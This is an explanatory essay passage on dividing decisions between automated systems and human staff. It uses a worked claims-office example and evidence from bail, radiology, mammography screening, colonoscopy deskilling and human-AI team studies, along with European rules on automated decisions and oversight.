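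3. Repeat this for other risk scores, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate, and compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate.

Without this method, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98% across two extreme assumptions: that every jailed defendant would have behaved well, or that every one would have misbehaved. The method still depends on how the researchers extend the line. A straight line puts the misconduct rate for all defendants at 14.7% and a more flexible one at 13.5%, though the main findings were similar either way.

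Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10%, about six people, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The shares are the same in the journal version of the paper.

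The better judges were like the others in age, politics and experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar records. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug or alcohol problems and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race.

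The weaker judges also relied too much on weak signs of risk, such as an address in another state, and too little on strong ones. They jailed more low-risk people after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, although that striking event was irrelevant to the cases before them. The extra jailing brought no detectable reduction in misconduct.

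To check that the better judges used outside facts, the researchers trained a second algorithm to predict each group's decisions from the data that the first one had. The better judges outperformed the algorithm that imitated them, so something beyond those data must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than the algorithm that imitated them, as Goldberg's clinicians had.

These results support both Meehl's broken-leg case and the warning that people see too many such cases. A court could not easily act on the differences between judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. The judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the study is weak evidence about what people can do with more time and a chance to ask questions.

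### How people handle rare cases

The overrides in the bail study include ordinary disagreements as well as unusual cases. Laboratory experiments give more direct evidence about unusual cases, and it suggests that people don't handle them well.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner and become more willing to answer "no", even though the tools are no harder to see.

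Trained people also miss more cases of a condition when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images as a separate set, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%. Part of the difference is that radiologists who expect more cancers need less evidence to flag an image, so they also raise more false alarms.

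People can also overlook something they have never seen in that setting. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla into one case. Although the gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, 20 of the radiologists did not report seeing it. This shows that someone looking for one thing can miss another in plain view, though it isn't a diagnostic error, because a gorilla has no medical meaning.

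The claims office should therefore ask how it learned that its officers are right on 85% of novel claims. If it tested them on a batch of claims they knew were novel, they were probably more alert than in their normal work, where one claim in 50 is novel. A better test would add novel claims whose correct answers are known to the officers' normal work, as in the mammogram study.

### Different people, different decisions

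A single accuracy figure for the officers also leaves out the differences between them. Mullainathan notes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and that the same judge decides differently from one day to the next, a variation psychologists call noise.

In a 1974 study, 50 US federal judges proposed sentences for identical case files. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In their book *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe a test at an insurance company in which claims adjusters separately valued the same claims. The typical difference between two adjusters was 43% of the average of their two valuations.

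An office could reduce some of this noise by having several officers decide each difficult claim. If each officer is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority decision of three officers will be right 93.9% of the time. Colleagues trained in the same office probably share some mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Anyone comparing a system with people should say whether they mean one tired officer, the average officer or a panel, because the system may be more accurate than one and less accurate than another.

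Noise can occasionally help a claimant who applies again, because a second officer may notice the letter that the first one ignored.

### Radiologists and general AI models on hard cases

Recent tests in radiology compare experts with current models on cases chosen to be difficult. A team at Ashoka University in India released one, Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), in September 2025. The best model at first was GPT-5, which got 30% of its diagnoses right. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that two months later Gemini 3.0 Pro got 51% right, making it the first general AI model to score higher than trainee radiologists, who got 45%. Board-certified radiologists got 83%.

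The team has since released a harder version to test newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable. It has 200 cases, requires a confidence rating with each diagnosis and allows the answer "I don't know". Radiologists scored 988.7 points out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Many of the models gave wrong findings with full confidence.

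The two versions of RadLE can't show how fast the gap is closing, because the older one reports the percentage of correct diagnoses and the newer one awards points that depend on confidence. The newer result still supports the view that specialists are better than general models at difficult images, though the specialists also found them hard and earned less than half of the available points. The models were general-purpose, so the result is only weak evidence about products built specifically to read scans.

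The choice of test cases can determine whether an automated system or the people it is compared with score higher. *ClinEdge* (2026) consists of 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics and radiology, that experienced clinicians expected to defeat pattern matching. In some, the patient's history conflicts with the images, and in others the right decision is not to intervene. For several of the multiple-choice questions, the designers took the wrong options from mistakes that AI systems had made in free-form answers. The test is therefore good for finding a model's weaknesses, but a poor basis for comparing models with doctors. For a fair comparison, testers would have to choose hard cases without regard to which side they expect to fail.

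### When the officers overtake the system

The claims office has the figures it needs to calculate when its officers become more accurate than its system. The system leads by three points on familiar claims (98% against 95%) and trails by 25 points on novel ones (60% against 85%). If q is the share of claims that are novel, the two are equally accurate when

3 × (1 − q) = 25 × q

which gives q = 3/28, or about 10.7%.

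| Share of claims that are novel | System's average accuracy | Officers' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| 10.7% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| 20% | 90.4% | 93.0% |

In an ordinary year, when 2% of claims are novel, the system is clearly more reliable than the officers. After a large fire, it could become less reliable than they are within weeks, even with no change in the system or the officers, because a larger share of claims would be novel.

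The crossover is uncertain. If the office tested both the system and the officers on the 92 novel claims from its audit, the 25-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, so the crossover could be anywhere from about 7% to 19%. It would also be higher if the officers did worse under pressure. If a surge of claims after a fire lowered their accuracy on novel claims from 85% to 70%, the system would stay ahead until 23% of claims were novel.

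The calculation also counts all errors equally. In an ordinary year, when 2% of claims are novel, the system makes 294 fewer errors than the officers on familiar claims and 50 more on novel ones. If an error on a novel claim does more than about six times as much harm as one on a familiar claim (294 / 50), the officers are the better choice even in an ordinary year.

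## Deciding whether a system should decide, advise or refer

Since its system is better on familiar claims and its officers are better on novel ones, the invented claims office has to decide how to divide the work between them. It has three possible arrangements:

- **Decide.** The system's answer takes effect on every claim, and no officer sees the claim first.
- **Advise.** The system recommends an answer on every claim, and an officer makes every decision.
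- **Refer.** The system decides some claims and passes the rest to an officer.

The same system can be suitable for advising a person but unsuitable for deciding alone. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of coding assistants, which became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code before using it. This works only if the reviewer catches the mistakes, and reviewers often miss them.

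### What each arrangement costs the claims office

Suppose an error causes 1 unit of harm on a familiar claim and 20 on a novel one, because a wrong refusal is hardest on a family that has just lost its home. The system alone makes 196 errors on familiar claims and 80 on novel ones, so it causes 196 + 20 × 80 = 1,796 units of harm a year. Officers alone make 490 errors on familiar claims and 30 on novel ones, so they cause 490 + 20 × 30 = 1,090 units.

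One formula covers every way of dividing the claims. Let f be the share of familiar claims on which the system's answer stands, and n the share of novel claims on which it does. Then

cost = 1,090 − 294f + 1,000n

The system makes 294 fewer errors than the officers on familiar claims, and 50 more on novel ones at 20 units each.

| Arrangement | f | n | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 100% | 100% | 1,796 |
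| Officers alone | 0% | 0% | 1,090 |
| Referral with a perfect detector | 100% | 0% | 796 |
| Referral with the office's detector | 95% | 30% | 1,111 |

Referral using the office's detector, which catches 70% of novel claims, is far better than the system alone but slightly worse than officers alone. For referral to do better than officers alone, the detector would have to catch more than about 72% of novel claims.

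That result depends heavily on the assumptions. If an error on a novel claim cost less than about 19 units instead of 20, the existing detector would be good enough. In a year when 10% of claims are novel, the detector would have to catch about 95% of them, because missing one costs far more than the system saves on a familiar claim.

### Labour, delay and harder claims

The table counts only errors, but officers' time also costs money. Officers decide 10,000 claims a year when working alone and 630 under referral. Referral saves them 9,370 decisions in exchange for about 21 more units of harm. If a unit is worth $200, referral is the best of the three real options in the table whenever an officer's decision costs between 44 cents and about $218. Almost any real salary would put the cost within that range, although an office may object to trading claimants' losses against its payroll.

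The harm from delay is harder to estimate. Claimants whose cases go to an officer wait longer than those the system pays at once, and after a fire most victims would be in the slower queue.

The calculation also assumes that the system is as accurate on the novel claims the detector misses as on those it catches. The missed claims might be easier, because they look more like familiar ones. If the system were right on 80% of the 60 missed claims, referral would cost about 871 units. But a claim can also look familiar because the form has no field for the fact that matters. If the system were right on only half of the missed claims, referral would cost about 1,231 units. The office would have to audit claims the detector did not flag to find out which figure is closer.

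### Whether advice improves decisions

Under the advice arrangement, f and n are the shares of familiar and novel claims on which an officer accepts the system's answer without forming a separate judgement. By the formula, advice costs less than officers alone only if n is less than about 29% of f. If officers accept the answer on 90% of familiar claims and 20% of novel ones, the cost is about 1,025 units. If they accept it on half of the novel claims instead, the cost rises to about 1,325 units, which is more than with officers alone.

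The largest summary of experiments on this question is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It expresses each result in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be combined.

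| Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually made better decisions with a system's advice than without it, but on average the person and system together did worse than the better of the two alone. A vendor can therefore truthfully report that its product improves staff decisions even if the product would have done better without the staff.

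The type of task also mattered. Teams showed losses when they had to choose between fixed options, as a claims officer does. They seemed to show gains when they had to create something, such as text or an image, but with only 34 results this could have been due to chance. Showing people the system's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

The better member is a demanding standard, because an office seldom knows in advance which member will be better. Results varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. All the experiments predate today's language models. The analysis used whatever measure each experiment reported, such as accuracy, so it did not give extra weight to rare and harmful errors.

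### When teams beat both members

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with one experiment in which the tasks differed but the design and the AI system's accuracy were the same. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the people's errors are independent of the system's.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | At least one of them right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
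| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

In both tasks, someone who always knew whether to trust the person or the system could have done much better than either alone. Participants came close to that with birds. With hotel reviews, they would have done better by accepting every answer the system gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the advice is wrong. The experiments did not test this directly, but it fits the results.

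The claims office is between these two cases, because its officers do worse than the system on most claims and better on a few. Having the system advise would help if officers could recognise those few claims, which is much easier when they read the claimant's letters than when they see only the form and the recommendation.

The alternative is to assign different parts of the work to people and the system in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had done this. On average, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two working alone, but the interval around that average ran from a substantial loss to a large gain.

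### Deference to wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists notice wrong advice. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
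|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, which should have made the radiologists warier than they would be with a more accurate system. Errors by a system that is right 98% of the time would be much harder to notice.

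Explaining a model's advice may not protect people from bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. When the parts of the X-ray that the biased model had used were highlighted, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the improvement could be due to chance. A highlighted area with no sign of disease should have warned clinicians not to rely on the advice.

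Changing how people receive the advice seems more promising. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that people followed wrong recommendations less often if they had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice or ask to see it. Participants liked these designs less than ones that simply displayed the advice, so an office that chooses software by staff satisfaction may end up with a design that makes staff more likely to follow wrong recommendations.

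When the claims office mixes claims with known answers into its officers' normal work, it can test for deference by attaching wrong recommendations to a few of those claims and counting how often the officers follow them. Unlike a satisfaction survey, this gives a direct estimate of n.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The best evidence from normal clinical work comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden with almost 106,000 women. Two radiologists usually read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. In the AI group, according to Lund University, the system advised radiologists by marking suspicious areas and used a risk score to decide whether one or two of them read each mammogram. It did not clear any woman without a radiologist.

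Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years after a woman's last round. Interval cancers are a good measure of harmful misses because they don't depend on how the radiologists or the system assessed the image.

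| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out a rate of interval cancers more than 20% higher than before. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met this standard. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the 95% interval includes 1. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant.

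The headline of ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) overstates the trial's findings. There were 38 larger interval cancers in the AI group and 48 in the other group, a difference that could easily arise by chance, and Gommers and colleagues report it only descriptively. The article also mentions earlier results from the trial, including 44% less screen-reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected.

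MASAI is strong evidence that a system can safely direct radiologists' attention in a screening programme like Sweden's. It does not show what would happen if the system cleared low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. It also can't separate the benefit of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images, because every woman in the AI group got both. The published averages don't show how well the arrangement detects unusual cancers, which could be missed more often if the system gives them a low score and only one radiologist reads the image.

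### Learned referral

A novelty detector flags a claim for being unusual, even if officers would do no better on it than the system. Learned referral instead trains the system on where people do better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed a version of this in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), and it is also known as learning to defer. A simple form has three steps:

1. Collect past cases with known right answers, together with the decisions that people made on them without the system's help.
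2. Train one model to estimate s, the chance that the system is right on a given case, and another to estimate h, the chance that a person is right.
3. Refer the case if c(h − s) > w, where c is the cost of an error and w is the cost of a person's time.

Suppose the office values the time an officer spends on a decision at 0.1 units. It should then refer a familiar claim only if an officer is at least ten percentage points more likely to be right than the system. For a novel claim, where an error counts as a loss of 20 units, half a percentage point is enough. Under this rule, a difficult claim can also stay with the system. If the system has a 60% chance of being right and an officer has 55%, referring the claim wastes the officer's time and makes an error more likely.

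*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how to train the system and the referral rule together. "Refer" is one more possible answer, and it counts as correct whenever the human expert was right. The system can then concentrate on the cases that people find hard, because being inaccurate on the cases it will refer does little harm.

Dvijotham and colleagues at Google tried a related method on past breast-screening records from the United Kingdom (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, 2023). Their rule would have produced 25% fewer false alarms than the existing procedure, in which two readers examine each image and a further review settles disagreements. It would have missed the same share of cancers and cut clinicians' work by 66%. These results are simulated,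 and no clinic used the rule to make decisions.

The method is weak on novel cases because it learns where officers do better from cases they have already decided, few of which are novel. The 92 claims from the office's audit would be a start, but they cover only the kinds of novelty that officers already knew to look for. If the form has no field for the fire service's letter, neither the system nor the referral rule can take the letter into account. The estimates of h also become outdated when experienced officers leave or their skills change.

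### Loss of skill

Referral and advice both assume that people remain as skilled as they were before the system was introduced. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) raised doubts about this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Doctors use colonoscopy to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and a common measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. The centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but switched it off on some days as part of a trial.

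In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it, a drop of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less focused and motivated without the system.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the system, so something else may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then had more room for other patients, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

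Another figure in the study is a reason for caution. When the doctors had the AI system, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is still below the 28.4% they had found before they started using it. Either the loss of skill was larger than the system's benefit, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences between the patients.

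A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI system, and counted the examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before | With AI | After removing AI |
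|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The system helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting performance once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. This trial was planned in advance and followed the same doctors throughout, so it deserves more weight than the Polish study. But it covers only 13 doctors, who typically did 100 to 300 examinations with the system, and it can't show what happens after years of use.

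The claims office faces a larger risk than either group of doctors did, because those doctors kept doing whole examinations. If the system decides 94% of the claims, officers will seldom see an ordinary one, and new officers may never learn what ordinary claims look like. If officers' accuracy on referred novel claims fell from 85% to 80%, they would make seven more errors a year, and the cost of referral would rise by 140 units. The office can guard against this by giving officers a regular share of ordinary claims to decide without the system, and can use those decisions to measure whether officers are getting worse.

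### Arguments that accuracy does not settle the matter

So far the question has been which arrangement causes the least harm through errors. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that a good score does not justify letting a system decide about people. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then decide based on that prediction. Their examples include software for bail, hiring, lending and child-protection investigations.

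They argue that a system can predict the wrong thing accurately. A US health product called ImpactPro predicted patients' future costs to find those who needed extra care. But people with poor access to care cost little even when they are very ill, so even a perfect forecast of costs would leave them out. An accurate prediction can also lead to a bad decision, such as jailing a defendant who will probably miss a hearing when the court could help him get there.

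Wang and colleagues say that to exercise a right to contest a decision, people need an explanation of it, access to the data about them, details of the model and a workable way to have mistakes corrected. They argue that providing all this takes so much staff time that it cancels much of the saving that made automation attractive. None of the eight systems they examined seemed to provide enough of this support.

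Their main example is the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. Many decisions relied on incorrect data that the parents could not get corrected. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. The algorithm was only part of the cause. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 also blamed ministers, officials, lawmakers and judges, who had applied a rule that a small mistake could cost a family its whole benefit, and an accurate system would have enforced that rule more thoroughly.

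The work needed to make decisions contestable depends on how many go against people. With a threshold of 80, the claims office's system refuses 414 claims a year, of which 95 are valid. Officers could reconsider all 414, about 4% of the office's claims, before any letter goes out. This is a form of referral in which the system can pay a claim by itself but can't refuse one. It would protect claimants from most of the harm for a modest amount of extra work, provided the officers read the files and don't simply confirm the refusals. Contestability is a much stronger argument against a system that turns most people down, such as software that rejects nine in ten job applicants.

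Wang and colleagues also worry that when a government agency buys a scoring system, it hands part of its policy to the developer, for example by accepting the developer's choice of what to predict. If the agency cannot explain that choice, voters and courts have nobody to hold to account for it. The researchers therefore want agencies and developers to justify such a system before using it, instead of leaving critics to prove that each one is harmful. They have written 27 questions to help with this, which they describe in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

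They do not argue that every such system is illegitimate. A travel agency does little harm if it wrongly predicts who might want a holiday. Their definition also fits some claims better than others. Evidence can show whether a fire destroyed someone's receipts, so an office can check a decision about that past event in a way that nobody can check a forecast of crime.

### The reply that people are harder to inspect

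If an office rejects a system, people make the decisions instead, and those decisions also need justifying. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (2020) that discrimination is extremely difficult to detect in human decisions, and that algorithms have to be specified much more precisely than human judgement usually is. An investigator can change one field on a form, run the system again and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can test an officer this way, because she will remember the claim when she sees it again, and she may not know why she refused it.

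Researchers can test people only indirectly. In an experiment described by Chicago Booth, employers received similar résumés with different names, and the résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more interview calls. The experiment showed that employers as a group discriminated, but a rejected applicant could not have used it to prove that a particular employer had.

This reply is persuasive about what inspection could achieve, but it applies only if someone is allowed to inspect the system. Wang and colleagues note that even experts can't fully understand COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to score defendants, because its developer does not disclose enough about it. A secret system has the disadvantages of a human decision-maker and also applies its mistakes to everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves accept that algorithms, as organisations use them today, can increase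 the risk of discrimination.

The dispute is therefore partly about what to compare. Wang and colleagues compare real systems with their developers' claims, while Kleinberg and colleagues compare algorithms as regulation could make them with people as they are. An office has to compare its actual system with its actual staff. People do not always do better, since most judges in the bail evidence did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But an office can't cite ease of inspection as a reason to use a system if its owner won't let outsiders test it.

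### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused benefit is such a decision. The article has three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
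- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights
- the person has explicitly consented.

When a decision is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. A public benefits office would normally rely on national law, which must set the safeguards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to state more directly when such decisions are allowed, so an office should check the current text.

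An office can't avoid Article 22 by having an officer click "approve" on everything. Guidance from European data protection authorities says that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A system that only advises officers may therefore fall under Article 22 if they nearly always follow its advice.

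Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties start on the same dates as the Act's accuracy requirements.

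Article 14 does not require a person to make each decision, so a high-risk system may operate under any of the three arrangements if the other laws allow it. (For identifying people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two people must generally confirm each match.)

Both laws rely on people noticing when a system is wrong, and the experiments with radiologists and clinicians suggest that being aware of the risk is not enough. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt faulty systems. He proposes instead that an agency show, before it uses a system, that it is suitable and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The claims office could do this by publishing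 its measured values of f and n.

### A checklist for choosing an arrangement

An office can go through these arrangements in order and adopt the first one whose conditions it meets.

1. **The system decides every case.**
   - The law allows it, and anyone affected can get a person to reconsider the decision.
   - On recent local cases, the system does at least as well as the staff on every kind of case in which an error does serious harm, including novel cases that the office has sampled separately.
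   - A limit on what the system may do, such as a cap on payments, keeps its worst error affordable, and the office can reverse its decisions.
   - Enough experienced staff remain to audit the system and take over from it.

   The claims office fails the second condition, because its system is less accurate than its officers on novel claims.

2. **The system decides some cases and refers the rest.**
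   - The conditions on law, limits and remaining staff still hold for the cases it decides.
   - The expected cost, including staff time and delay, is lower than that of the system alone or the staff alone.
   - The office has measured what share of novel cases the referral rule catches, and repeats the test whenever the system changes.
   - Staff can handle the referrals even in a surge.
   - Staff regularly decide some ordinary cases without the system.

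The claims office can meet the cost condition in an ordinary year once it counts labour. After a large fire, it should send every claim from the affected district to an officer.

3. **The system advises and a person decides every case.**
   - A trial on the same cases shows that people with the advice do better than people without it, after weighting errors by their harm.
   - The trial includes wrong advice, and people reject enough of it.
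   - The person can see relevant facts that the system can't, and records a provisional decision before seeing the advice.
   - The person has the time and authority to disagree.

4. **People decide every case.** This is the arrangement to keep if the office can't meet the conditions for the other three or doesn't yet have the evidence to tell. It can run the system silently in the meantime to collect that evidence.
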